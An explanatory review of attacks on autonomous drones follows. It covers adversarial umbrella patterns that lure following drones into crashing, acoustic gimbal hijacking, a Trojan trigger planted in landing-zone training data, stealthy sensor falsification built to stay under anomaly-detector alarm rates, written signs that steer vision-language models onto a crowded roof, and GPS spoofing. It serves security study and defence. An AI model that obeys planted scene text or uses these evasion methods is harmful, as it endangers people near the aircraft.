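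The formula also explains why it is difficult to make a drone crash. If *r* stays the same during the approach, the drone stops at a fixed distance. To bring it from 12 metres to half a metre, *r* has to fall to 0.07, which means the box must shrink to an area only 7 centimetres wide on the umbrella.

### Computing the pattern for the whole approach

A pattern computed for a drone 12 metres away may fail at 3 metres, where the camera records it with 16 times as many pixels. The Irvine researchers therefore simulated the drone moving closer as they computed the pattern, a step they call progressive distance-pulling.

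The researchers started with real aerial video of people opening an umbrella and pointing it at a drone. For each image, software used the umbrella's size to estimate how far away the drone was. It then reduced this distance in steps, enlarged the image to match each new distance, and drew the pattern onto a three-dimensional model of the umbrella. The resulting series of artificial images showed what the drone would record if the attack were working.

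At each step, the formula gives the largest *r* that would still bring the drone to the next distance. For the example above, with the drone starting at 12 metres, the limits are:

| Next distance | Largest *r* (ratio of lengths) |
|---|---|
| 6 m | 0.83 |
| 3 m | 0.42 |
| 1.5 m | 0.21 |
| 0.5 m | 0.07 |

The software then adjusted one pattern *P* to work across all the images and distances. Leaving out the terms added to evade particular defences, it minimised

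$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{NMT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(w_1\|b_{ijt}-b^{*}_{t}\|-w_2\log c_{ijt}\Big)+w_3\,\mathrm{TV}(P)\right]$$

There are *N* images, *M* candidate boxes in each and *T* simulated distances. The first term is the difference between the tracker's box *b* and the small box *b*\* that the attacker wants. The second rewards a high confidence score *c*, because these drones follow a box only if its score is high enough. TV is the same smoothness term as in the patches for car roofs, and the *w* values weight the terms. 𝔼 averages over small errors in pointing the umbrella, rotation of up to 20 degrees, and changes in brightness and colour.

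The researchers tested the patterns on recorded video against four trackers. MixFormer is a Transformer, a type of network that compares all parts of an image with one another. The other three are versions of SiamRPN, which uses CNNs. The researchers counted the frames in which the tracker locked onto a small enough part of the umbrella with enough confidence, and averaged the counts over a range of thresholds. As a simple comparison, they also tested an umbrella with an ordinary photograph of the tracked person on it.

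| Image on the umbrella | MixFormer | SiamRPN (AlexNet) | SiamRPN (ResNet) | SiamRPN (MobileNet) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the person | 46.3% | 37.2% | 24.9% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| Pattern without simulated approach | 42.0% | 17.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 33.9% |
| Pattern with simulated approach | 78.7% | 35.6% | 50.8% | 49.1% | 53.6% |

Simulating the approach clearly helped, since the pattern computed without it did no better on average than a photograph. The photograph did slightly better than the full method on one tracker, but it has to match the person and the place. When both were new, the photograph's average fell to 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for the computed pattern.

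### The white-box test, with the drone carried by hand

For the white-box tests, the researchers had the patterns printed on real umbrellas and built a drone that ran each of the four trackers. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it. When the box was as large as it had been at the start, the researchers recorded the distance. They used seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres.

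| Tracker | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, simulated approach | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet), simulated approach | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet) | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The three distances stand for the range of a net gun, the range of the projected lights in *DoubleStar*, and a collision. The first column is the least informative. If the starting distances were spaced a metre apart, four of the seven trials began at 9 metres or closer, so they would have counted as successes without any attack.

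The last column is much stronger evidence. Both patterns tested with the simulated approach brought the drone within half a metre every time, while no pattern without it did so at all. Video of the printed umbrellas shows why. The box on the ordinary patterns stayed on the same area, such as a shape resembling a person, so *r* hardly changed. On the patterns computed for the whole approach, the box closed around smaller and smaller details as the camera came nearer.

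Carrying the drone tests, with real images, whether the tracker's errors would keep producing commands to move forward. It leaves out the drone's momentum, the wind and any obstacle avoidance that might stop the aircraft before it hits the umbrella. The 100% result therefore applies only to the tracker and the distance rule together, and a flying drone might do worse or better.

### Flights against three consumer drones

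The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they had not seen. Each made ten flights. An observer walked beside the flight path and used markers on the ground to estimate the horizontal distance, which the researchers combined with the drone's reported height.

| Drone | Starting distance | Drawn within 9 m | Drawn within 6 m | Crash (within 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
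| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

The two smaller drones always follow at about 2 metres, so the longer distances don't apply to them. Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Screenshots on the *FlyTrap* poster show the Mini 4 Pro descending from 7.3 to 5.3 metres during one approach and, by the last image, moving forwards at 5 metres per second. The green tracking box had closed around a small part of the umbrella, which is good evidence that the false box caused the movement. In another flight, the attacker caught the approaching drone with a net gun. In the HoverAir demonstration, the attacker hit the drone with the umbrella once it was close enough, so a "crash" did not always mean that the drone flew into something by itself.

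The researchers suspect that the two light drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracking state. A simpler explanation could be that they started closer. By the distance formula, with *λ* at 0.6, an *r* of 0.42 is enough to bring a drone from 2 metres to half a metre, whereas from 12 metres *r* must fall to 0.07. A pattern with a fixed *r* could therefore crash the small drones and still leave the Mini 4 Pro several metres away. Starting all three drones at the same distance would help to separate these explanations, but the small drones' factory settings did not allow it.

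Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. The researchers had computed its pattern on MixFormer, without the simulated approach, and it looks rather like a standing person. The umbrellas computed on the three CNN trackers failed. These results fit the transfer tests on recorded video, where patterns without the simulated approach scored 13.1% on average, those with it scored only 4.0%, and the successful MixFormer pattern scored 18.2%. Simulating the approach, which made the white-box attack so effective, also made the pattern more specific to one network. An attacker who doesn't know the drone's tracker therefore has to accept a pattern that draws the drone in less strongly at close range.

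Two comparisons suggest that the pattern itself drew the drones in. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests. One of the umbrellas that failed had a similar range of brightness to the one that worked, so brightness alone does not explain the result.

The flights did not test an ordinary picture of a person on the umbrella. The successful pattern resembles a small person, and on recorded video a photograph did slightly better against MixFormer than the pattern without the simulated approach (46.3% to 42.0%). A cheap printed picture might therefore have drawn in the commercial drones too. That would be worse for manufacturers, because an attacker would need no knowledge of neural networks.

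An attacker also has to be the person the drone is following, or stand in for them, and must point the umbrella at the camera. In simulation, the pattern still worked when the umbrella was pointed about 10 degrees off, but was much weaker at 30 degrees. Someone who wants to get rid of a drone that is following them can easily meet these conditions. The researchers mention stalking victims as possible users, as well as criminals who want to stop a police drone.

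### Three defences that look for inconsistencies

Several published defences check a network's output against something else that should agree with it. The Irvine researchers tested three defences, each of a different type, and computed new patterns designed to evade the first two.

The defence PercepGuard uses a small network to classify an object based only on how its box changed shape and moved over the last ten frames. It raises an alarm if a box labelled as a person behaves like something else. The basic umbrella patterns set off the alarm in 60.7% of cases on average, because their boxes did not have a person's proportions. When the researchers also required the false box to be tall and narrow, the rate fell to 2.8%. Normal tracking caused alarms in 0.7% of cases, so the defence could hardly distinguish the new patterns from an ordinary person.

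VOGUES runs two more networks alongside the tracker, so an attacker must mislead all three with one pattern. An object detector has to find a person at the tracked location, and a pose estimator has to find a body that moves plausibly.

| What the camera recorded | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Person without umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with plain umbrella | – | 66.3% |
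| Basic attack pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The researchers count the result against VOGUES as a success because the adapted pattern caused fewer alarms than a plain umbrella. An operator who wanted the drone to keep following people with umbrellas would have to ignore alarms at this rate, and would then also miss the attack. But 52.4% is still a high rate, and if the software repeated the check throughout an approach lasting several seconds, at least one alarm would be very likely. An operator willing to stop following whenever someone opens an umbrella could therefore still use the defence. The researchers also adapted VOGUES from tracking several objects to tracking one, and retrained its pose component because the original was not public, so the original system might have done somewhat better.

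The VisionGuard defence predicts a vehicle's next speed from its recent speeds and raises an alarm if the measured speed differs too much. This works against attacks on object detectors when the detector's output flickers from frame to frame and makes the vehicle jerk. A tracker's false box changes smoothly, so the drone's approach is smooth too. In a simulator, the attack triggered no alarm at any setting tested, including settings at which normal tracking triggered one. The test used only one attack sequence of about 130 frames, which is enough to show a weakness in the idea but not to measure how often the defence would fail.

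Evading these defences weakened the attack only slightly. On recorded video, adding the constraints lowered the patterns' scores by at most about 10 percentage points, and raised them on one tracker. However, the patterns adapted to PercepGuard and VOGUES were tested only digitally, not on commercial drones in flight.

None of the three defences measures the distance to the person directly, as a stereo camera or lidar could. In the earlier example, either sensor would measure 3.6 metres where the drone's following rule still implied 12, and the software could stop the approach whatever the pattern looked like. To mislead both the rule and the sensor, an attacker would need a pattern that also disturbs depth measurement, or a second attack. The researchers did not test this combination.

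### Sound that turns the camera

A tracker can also fail when its camera moves unexpectedly, even if the pattern in front of it is ordinary. Many following drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. Its motors turn the camera to cancel any rotation that its gyroscope registers. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to make the gyroscope register rotation that was not there, so the motors turned the camera away from where it should have pointed.

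This works because the gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating weight, which swings when hit by sound at the right pitch. The electronics don't measure the swing often enough to follow it, so the fast vibration appears in the data as a slow rotation, just as a fast-spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. The attack reverses the signal whenever the false rotation is about to change direction, which keeps the camera drifting to one side.

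The tracker looks for a person near their position in the previous image. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, one gimbal could turn at up to 2.35 radians per second. With the illustrative camera at 30 images a second, turning at that speed shifts the whole scene by about 78 pixels between images. Two people 1.5 metres apart and 10 metres away are 150 pixels apart in the image, so within two images the second person can appear where the first one was, and the tracker may transfer its box to them. Doubling the frame rate halves the shift between images, and it made the attack less successful in the simulations.

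Across five trackers and two simulated gimbals, the box switched to the wrong person or vehicle in 75.0% of runs, and the tracker lost its target in another 18.6%, for a total of 93.6%. Strong simulated gusts without sound caused a switch in at most 17.6% of runs for any tracker. More advanced trackers were no safer, and those that compare appearance often switched more reliably because they found the second person where simpler ones were left with no target. A poster on the same work, *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, gives higher totals, 98.3% in its abstract and 96.1% in its text, but the full paper's figure is the better one to use.

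In physical trials, most of them with the drone on a bench, the attack switched or disabled the tracking in 95.5% of cases. In flight, the drone's built-in tracker switched to the wrong person in 60% of trials, and switched or lost its target in 80%. The drone was hovering at about 5 metres, and Li and colleagues judged the result by the tracking box, so these trials do not show how far the drone would have followed the wrong person.

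The sound source in the flight trials was attached to the drone, which an attacker would need physical access to do, for example during maintenance. Li and colleagues also tested a speaker that did not touch the drone, but only on the bench and about 10 centimetres from the gimbal. They suggest that specialised sound emitters or lasers could work from more than 100 metres away, but they tested neither against a flying drone. The attacker also needs an identical gimbal to study beforehand and has to know which way the camera is pointing during the attack.

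Li and colleagues consider comparing the camera images with the gyroscope readings a promising defence. If the gyroscope measures a rotation but the background in the images has not moved accordingly, one of the two must be wrong. Visual odometry can provide the same kind of check against false GPS positions. Both checks share a weakness, because an attacker may be able to disturb the images as well.

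### What this means for a drone that follows nobody

Amazon's MK30 flies to a fixed drop point, so it has no stored box whose size it must maintain. If someone in the yard opened one of these umbrellas, the pattern would not make the drone approach them. A drone whose cameras are fixed to its body is even less vulnerable to the sound attack, because it has no gimbal to turn the view.

The part that could carry over is the step from box size to distance. A drone with one camera can estimate how far away an object is if the software assumes its real size *S*. For a box *p* pixels tall, the distance is

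$$Z=\frac{fS}{p}$$

Any error in the size of the box causes an error in the estimated distance. If an attack halves the height of the box around an object 10 metres away, the software places the object at 20 metres. A planner that used this figure would brake or turn too late, even though the detector had found and labelled the object correctly. Neither the confidence scores nor a test that counted only missed objects would reveal the error.

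The same formula can fail without an attacker. If the software assumes that people are 1.7 metres tall, it will estimate that a 1.1-metre child standing 6 metres away is 9.3 metres away. A following drone avoids this error because it compares the person only with their own earlier box, but a delivery drone that meets a stranger in a garden has no earlier box to use. When the drone is directly overhead, the person's height doesn't help, and the size of the box depends on their shoulders, posture and whatever they are carrying.

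The effect of a wrong distance also depends on the controller's goal. A following drone adjusts its position to keep the box around its target at a set size, so it keeps moving forwards while the box is too small. A delivery drone flies to a position on a map and uses the distance to an obstacle only to determine whether and when to leave its route. The same error would therefore make it react late near the obstacle, but would not draw it towards the attacker from farther away.

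No public evidence shows that the MK30 estimates distance from box size, and the stereo vision in Amazon's 2019 design needs no assumption about an object's size. The risk is greater for simpler aircraft with a single camera and few other sensors. It also extends to objects whose size the designers chose, such as printed landing markers. If a drone calculates its height from a marker's apparent size, a copy at half the expected size would make it calculate twice its true height.

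## False landing markers, hidden triggers and the choice of a drop zone

Some drones land by looking for a printed marker. In an emergency, there may be no marked landing zone nearby, as *ViVa-SAFELAND* (2025) points out, and the drone then has to find clear ground by itself. A delivery drone does something similar each time it checks a customer's yard. Researchers have misled landing software by altering its training images, moving the marker in its camera images, and putting up written signs.

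### Markers, ground types and language models

A common type of marker is the ArUco marker, a square with a black-and-white pattern. The drone's height above it, *Z*, follows from the marker's apparent size, as in the formula for distance from box size. If the marker's centre is *s*ₓ pixels to the right of the image centre and *s*ᵧ pixels below it, its horizontal position relative to a camera pointing straight down is

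$$X=\frac{Z\,s_x}{f}\qquad Y=\frac{Z\,s_y}{f}$$

If the example camera is 5 metres above the marker and the marker's centre is 200 pixels right of the image centre, the drone has to move 1 metre to the right. This calculation gives the landing point but doesn't show whether anyone is standing there.

On unmarked ground, many systems use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, grass or person to every pixel. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) converts these classes into six levels of landing risk. Training such networks requires aerial images with every pixel labelled, which are expensive to produce. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) avoids this expense by training a network only on computer-generated scenes, then tests it on real drone footage. A segmentation network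 still has no class for a hazard that its developers left out.

Vision-language models can name hazards that are not on a fixed list. In *See&Say*, Ghazanfari and Wei used OpenAI's o3 to revise the hazard list of a detector that works alongside a depth test.

### How *See&Say* looks for another place to drop the parcel

The depth test counts a pixel as flat if the depth changes only slightly at four or more of the nine pixels in the block around it. Before this test, the software rescales the depths in each image to run from 0 to 1. If the depths in view span 2 metres, a box 40 centimetres tall makes a step of 0.2. A tree that extends the span to 8 metres reduces the same step to 0.05, which is easier to miss.

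If the intended drop pad is blocked, the software covers the image with circles about as large as the pad and calculates how much of each one is safe:

$$\text{safe}(c)=1-\frac{\text{unsafe pixels in circle }c}{\text{all pixels in circle }c}$$

In the strictest setting tested, a circle had to be at least 95% safe. The vision-language model then ranks the remaining circles by safety and by the user's preferences, such as keeping away from people.

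A percentage rule is risky because a circle can pass with a person inside it. From above, a person's head and shoulders cover perhaps 0.15 square metres, and a circle with a radius of 1 metre covers 3.14. The person fills about 4.8% of the circle, so the circle passes the 95% test even if the map marks the person perfectly. The ranking step might still reject the circle, but a rule that excluded any circle containing a person would be safer.

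Ghazanfari and Wei compared their system with its individual parts on the 120 frames from Fairfax. Average precision, in the last column, measures how well each method separated safe circles from unsafe ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Share of unsafe area found | Share of flagged area that was unsafe | Average precision for drop zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard detector, ten standard categories | 8.1% | 99.7% | 0.344 |
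| Depth test alone | 61.8% | 96.5% | 0.741 |
| Vision-language model alone | 68.4% | 70.6% | 0.633 |
| *See&Say* | 86.8% | 91.3% | 0.969 |

The combination clearly did better than any part alone, although it still missed 13% of the unsafe area. For the simpler question of whether the intended pad was safe, most of the improvement came from a better list of hazards. Listing every object in the scene raised the detector's success rate from 48.3% to 91.6%. *See&Say* did better still, reaching 95.8% even with one frame instead of five, partly because the model also treated people close to the pad as a danger, whereas the detector counted only objects that overlapped the pad.

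*See&Say* doesn't run in real time. Ghazanfari and Wei suggest running the language model about every 15 seconds, which would allow only one or two checks during the MK30's 27-second vertical descent. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 21 metres between checks, so a faster detector would be needed to detect people during that time. Ghazanfari and Wei did not test the system against an attacker.

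### A trigger hidden during training

A Trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a wrong label. If *ρ* is the share of altered images, *t* the trigger and *y*ₜ the wrong label, training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x\oplus t),y_t)\big]$$

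where *x* ⊕ *t* is an image with the trigger pasted in. The first term favours correct answers on ordinary images, and the second favours the wrong answer when the trigger is present. The network can satisfy both by learning the trigger as one more visual cue. It then behaves normally in any test that uses ordinary images.

*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* applied this method to landing pads. The researchers flew a custom-built aircraft over various pads and extracted more than 5,000 images from the video. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and added a trigger, a small chessboard pattern, to 30% of the training images, or roughly 900. The abstract names DroNet, but the researchers describe using VGG16, an older image classifier, with new final layers for recognising landing zones and obstacles.

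The network classified 96.4% of images correctly in a clean test and 73.3% in a test that included images with triggers. The paper doesn't make clear how many images in the second test carried the trigger, so the strength of the attack is uncertain. If all of them did, the attack was weak for a Trojan, because the network still classified almost three-quarters of them correctly. If only 30% did, as in training, and accuracy on the rest was unchanged, the network was right on only about 19% of the images with the trigger.

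The 96.4% figure is probably too optimistic if the researchers divided the video frames at random, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and the test images would closely resemble the training images. The researchers also report no result for a network trained without altered images, so part of the drop might come simply from the pattern covering some of the pad. The study included no flight in which the network's output controlled the landing.

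A Trojan changes *θ* before the drone flies, and the attacker can choose almost any pattern as the trigger. An adversarial perturbation leaves *θ* unchanged and exploits errors that the network already makes, so the attacker has to compute it. A Trojan is therefore easier to use on the day of the attack, but only someone who had access to the training images or the finished network can plant one. The 30% share in this study would require a great deal of access. A company that collects and labels its own images is mainly at risk from insiders and suppliers. If it installs the same network on every drone, the same trigger could affect the whole fleet.

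The effect on the flight depends on the label the attacker chose. In the paper's example, the network learns to classify a safe landing zone as unsafe, which would turn the drone away from a good pad. Teaching it to accept an obstructed pad would be more dangerous. Retraining on perturbed images helped DroNet somewhat against pixel noise, but it would not necessarily correct either error, because those images do not contain the trigger. The more direct defences are to control who can change the training data and to look for groups of images with suspicious labels.

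### A false marker with matching sensor data

Khazraei and colleagues attacked a drone whose software measured the landing marker correctly. They assumed the attacker could read and replace all data sent to the controller, including camera images, GPS positions and inertial measurements. The attacker redraws the marker at a false position in the image and changes the other readings to match.

Suppose the drone is 5 metres up and 1 metre east of the marker. The attacker redraws the marker at the centre of the image and shifts the reported GPS position 1 metre to the west. The camera and GPS now both place the drone directly above the marker, so the drone descends 1 metre east of the real marker. If the attacker changed only the image, the GPS position would still be 1 metre east of the marker and would contradict the camera.

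The researchers define stealth by comparing two probabilities. The first, *p*ᵀᴰ, is the probability that an anomaly detector raises an alarm during the attack. The second, *p*ᶠᴬ, is the probability that it raises one during normal flight. An attack is *ε*-stealthy if every possible detector satisfies

$$p^{TD}\le p^{FA}+\varepsilon$$

If *ε* is 0.01, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could raise an alarm at most 2% of the time during the attack. An operator could hardly distinguish that from ordinary false alarms.

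To meet this condition, the false position has to change the way a real drone moves. A sudden jump of 1 metre would conflict with the motor commands and the laws of motion. The attacker therefore starts with a tiny error *s* and lets it grow according to

$$s_{t+1}=F(\hat{x}_t,u_t)-F(\hat{x}_t-s_t,u_t)$$

Here *F* is a model of how the drone moves, *u* stands for its motor commands, and *x̂* is the attacker's estimate of its true position, speed and tilt. The formula compares how the real drone and an imaginary one that differs from it by *s* would respond to the same commands. In a simplified calculation, a tilt error of 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) causes a sideways acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared. The resulting position error reaches 1 metre after about 4.5 seconds and 3 metres after about 8.

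Khazraei and colleagues tested the attack in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, with a drone that followed or landed on a moving vehicle carrying an ArUco marker. When the drone was following the vehicle, the attack moved it up to 3 metres off its path. When it was trying to land, the attack moved it 1 metre from the marker. In each case, the vehicle had by then left the camera's view. One anomaly detector compared the sensor readings with the values expected from the drone's motion, and the other had learned normal flight from data. The researchers set both to a false-alarm rate of 1%:

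| Size of the starting error | Alarm rate, following (motion-based / learned) | Alarm rate, landing (motion-based / learned) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% / 1.4% | 1.1% / 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 26% / 55% | 55% / 79% |

A patient attacker could therefore avoid both detectors, while one who began with a large error would probably set off an alarm. Changing only the images was much less effective. In one of the two tasks, the detectors raised an alarm every time the deviation reached 0.6 metres. In the other, the alarm rates at 0.5 metres were 81% and 67%. The paper's text and table captions disagree about which task is which, but the main result holds for both.

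The software correctly calculates a position from a false image, so the attack does not depend on a weakness of neural networks, and training the software on perturbed images would not help. A sensor whose data the attacker could not change might help, because the stealth condition covers only detectors that use the falsified data. Neither detector checked the images for signs of editing, and the researchers made the images simply by moving and resizing the vehicle on a similar background.

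A 1-metre error would probably fall within Amazon's 5-metre clearance at a customer's address, but it would matter more for a drone landing on a small docking station or a vehicle.

Moving the real marker would be simpler than falsifying data. If someone shifts a landing pad by 2 metres, the camera measures its new position correctly, and the difference may be small enough to pass as ordinary GPS error. A printed pattern also contains no proof of who placed it. The operator could cap how far the drone may move from its planned drop point, but this would only limit the error, not remove it.

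### Written signs that change the landing site

A vision-language model can also read text in the scene, and a typographic attack exploits this by placing misleading words in the camera's view. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early example in which a handwritten label on an object made the model CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. CLIP compares images with text, and some of its components pass information about written words into the final comparison, where it can outweigh the object's appearance. The paper also cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which such attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26%.

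In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used these models to choose emergency landing sites in simulation. A depth network first finds flat surfaces, the language model ranks up to five of them, and the drone flies to the best one. The model then checks a closer image before the drone descends. With GPT-5, every landing in two prepared scenes was safe, but each answer took about 26 seconds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, each answer took about 4 seconds, and the drone landed safely in at least 80% of runs. The researchers assumed that the camera could be trusted and left tests of misleading text for future work.

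Several of the same researchers tested such text in a related landing task. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave a model a simulated drone image of two rooftops, one empty and one crowded with people, and asked it to choose the safer one. The attacker put a sign on the crowded roof. The attack was black-box, although the attacker knew the instructions that the drone's software gave the model.

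The researchers looked for one sign that worked across many images:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi))=y^t\big]$$

Here *π* is the sign's wording and colours, *g* places the sign in image *I*ᵢ, *p* is the drone's instruction to the model *f*, and *y*ᵗ is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images in which the model chooses the crowded roof. A second language model proposed wordings and received feedback on which had worked. A search program then chose the best combination of wording and colours.

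| Test | Crowded roof chosen, GPT-4o | Crowded roof chosen, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 0% | 15.5% |
| Sign from an older method, SceneTAP | 6.3% | 26.5% |
| Optimised colours, wording from SceneTAP | 6.3% | 26.0% |
| Selected wordings, plain colours | 25.5% | 58.8% |
| Optimised wording and colours | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Same sign, new images | 71.4% | 52.2% |

The wording mattered most, but colour also made a large difference for GPT-4o. An arbitrary sign would therefore probably work much less often than the headline figures suggest. On the new images, InternVL2.5 chose the crowded roof in 21.9% of tests even without a sign, and adding the sign raised that rate by about 30 percentage points.

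Burbano and colleagues call the result on new images "transferability", but they optimised the signs for each model separately, so the results do not show whether a sign made for GPT-4o would work on another model. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found in *Reading Between the Pixels* that vulnerability to written text varies considerably between models, which makes such transfer uncertain. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are also older models, so the exact rates may not apply to systems in use in 2026.

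In a closed-loop test in the AirSim simulator, the drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. With no sign present, it always landed on the clear roof. When a sign on the debris-covered roof described it as safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The model's explanation was that this roof had a clear indication of safety, while the other looked empty but had none. This is strong evidence that the sign changed the flight path, although only in one simulated scene.

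The physical tests used a small ground vehicle instead of a drone. Another vehicle blocked its way, and printed signs carried instructions to go ahead. GPT-4o gave the unsafe command in 88% to 93% of tests with a sign and about 4% without one. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 42% to 54% with a sign and 17% without. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but still cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Real signs can affect such a model under varied lighting, but a camera on a descending drone is much farther from them.

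Distance limits this attack less than it limits a finely detailed patch. With the illustrative camera, letters 30 centimetres tall measure about 8 pixels from 40 metres and 75 pixels from 4 metres. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that success dropped sharply when the object carrying the text filled only 3% of the image. The text becomes easier to read as a drone descends, whereas a computed patch may stop working when its apparent size changes.

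### Whether a language model removes the weakness

Burbano and colleagues also tested an ordinary adversarial patch on a third vision-language model, LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image made it choose the wrong roof in 10% of tests, and even one covering 64% succeeded in only 40%. They suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning made it more resistant. The results are weak evidence of general resistance, because they tested one kind of patch on one model and did not design the patch to influence the reasoning. Vision-language models also contain a network that processes pixels, and the researchers cite earlier work in which altered images bypassed such models' safety training.

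A vision-language model can recognise more hazards than a CNN, as the *See&Say* results show, and may be harder to mislead with a patch. But it probably adds a new weakness, because it can also treat words in the scene as evidence or instructions. An attacker can find misleading words by trial and error without knowing the model's parameters.

The damage a sign could do depends on what the model controls. In *See&Say*, the model judges whether the pad is safe and also edits the hazard detector's list, so a sign that misled it might both change the judgement and remove a hazard from the list. The depth test would still run separately and could reveal a person or a large object, though perhaps not a thin cable. In the system by Ortiz and colleagues, the second check offers less protection than it seems to, because the same model looks at the same roof again, with the sign now larger in the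 image. There are no published results on how either system performs against such signs.

A more independent design would let the language model add hazards but never remove one that another sensor had found. A misleading sign could then stop a delivery, but could not by itself make the drone ignore a person whom the depth test or detector had found. The drone would abandon more deliveries, because it would also act on the model's false alarms.

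Removing text from the images is another possible defence, but Burbano and colleagues object that robots in public places sometimes need to read unexpected signs. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) notes that the ability to read road signs also exposes a self-driving car to this attack. The objection about unexpected signs is weaker for a delivery drone, which already has its destination and rarely needs instructions from the ground. The drone could treat any text near the drop point as a reason for caution, and accept changes to the delivery only through the customer's account. A warning about wet concrete would then still prevent a drop, but a sign declaring the ground safe would have no effect.

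## False GPS positions, and the camera as a check on them

Signs, markers and printed patterns affect a drone only while they are in its camera's view. A counterfeit GPS signal works by radio, so it can reach the drone in cruise as well as near the ground. The camera may help counter a false signal, because its images show the ground the drone is really flying over. How much it helps depends on what the software compares the images with, and on whether an attacker can mislead the camera at the same time.

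### From arrival times to a position

Each GPS satellite continuously transmits the time, its orbit and a repeating code. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming signal, which gives the arrival time. Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light gives a distance. But the receiver's clock is not accurate enough for this, so every distance contains the same unknown error. Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS-WASP*, write the apparent distance *ρ* to satellite *j* as

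$$\rho_j=\|P-S_j\|+c\,\delta t$$

where *P* is the receiver's position, *S*ⱼ is the satellite's position, *c* is the speed of light and *δt* is the clock error.

In one dimension, the only unknowns are one coordinate and the clock error, so two transmitters are enough. Suppose a drone hovers on a straight line between two transmitters 3,000 metres apart, 1,200 metres from the western one. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the signals take 4 and 6 microseconds to arrive. The drone's clock is 1 microsecond fast, so the receiver measures 5 and 7 microseconds, or 1,500 and 2,100 metres. These distances add up to 3,600 metres instead of 3,000, so the receiver subtracts half of the extra 600 metres from each and correctly places the drone 1,200 metres from the western transmitter.

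Now an attacker delays only the western signal, by 0.2 microseconds. The apparent distances become 1,560 and 2,100 metres, which together are 660 metres too long. Subtracting 330 metres from each puts the drone at 1,230 metres, 30 metres east of its true position. The receiver cannot detect the error from these numbers, because a slightly larger clock error would account for the other 30 metres of delay.

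### Why outsiders can imitate the signals

The codes and message formats of civilian GPS are public, so anyone can build a receiver or generate signals that a receiver will accept. Military signals use a longer, secret code. GPS satellites are about 20,000 km up, so their signals are very weak on the ground (Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, 2022, *SemperFi*). A nearby transmitter can easily overpower them, and the receiver then follows the stronger signal.

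GPS spoofing already happens outside laboratories. Tibaldo and colleagues write that aircraft pilots have reported more and more suspected spoofing in several parts of the world, and *SemperFi* cites reports of thousands of affected ships in Shanghai. A delivery drone within range of a spoofing transmitter could receive a false position even if nobody was targeting it.

One defence is to sign the satellite's message cryptographically, so that the receiver can verify who sent it. Europe's Galileo satellites have such a service. But the attacker in the example changed only the message's arrival time. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) showed in *Cryptography Is Not Enough* that an attacker can give a receiver any false position without breaking the cryptography. According to Tibaldo and colleagues, the attacker does this by delaying the signals of selected satellites.

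*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists another defence, a hidden watermark in the signal, as effective against all types of spoofing, though no satellite system has deployed it yet. That seems overstated, because a genuine signal that arrives late would still carry the watermark, and the receiver would need another way to detect the delay.

### Correcting an error that does not exist

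When the receiver in the example gives 1,230 metres instead of 1,200, the autopilot flies west until the reading returns to 1,200, which leaves the drone 30 metres west of its post.

The drone stops after 30 metres only if the false position moves with it, always staying 30 metres east of the true one. If the counterfeit signal reports a single fixed point, flying west doesn't change the report, so the autopilot keeps correcting. A simple autopilot shows how large the difference is. It flies at 0.5 metres per second for every metre of error, and the attack begins with a false error of 10 metres to the east:

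| Time since the attack began | Distance flown west, false position moves with the drone | Distance flown west, false position stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 6.3 m | 10 m |
| 10 s | 9.9 m | 50 m |
| 60 s | 10 m | 300 m |

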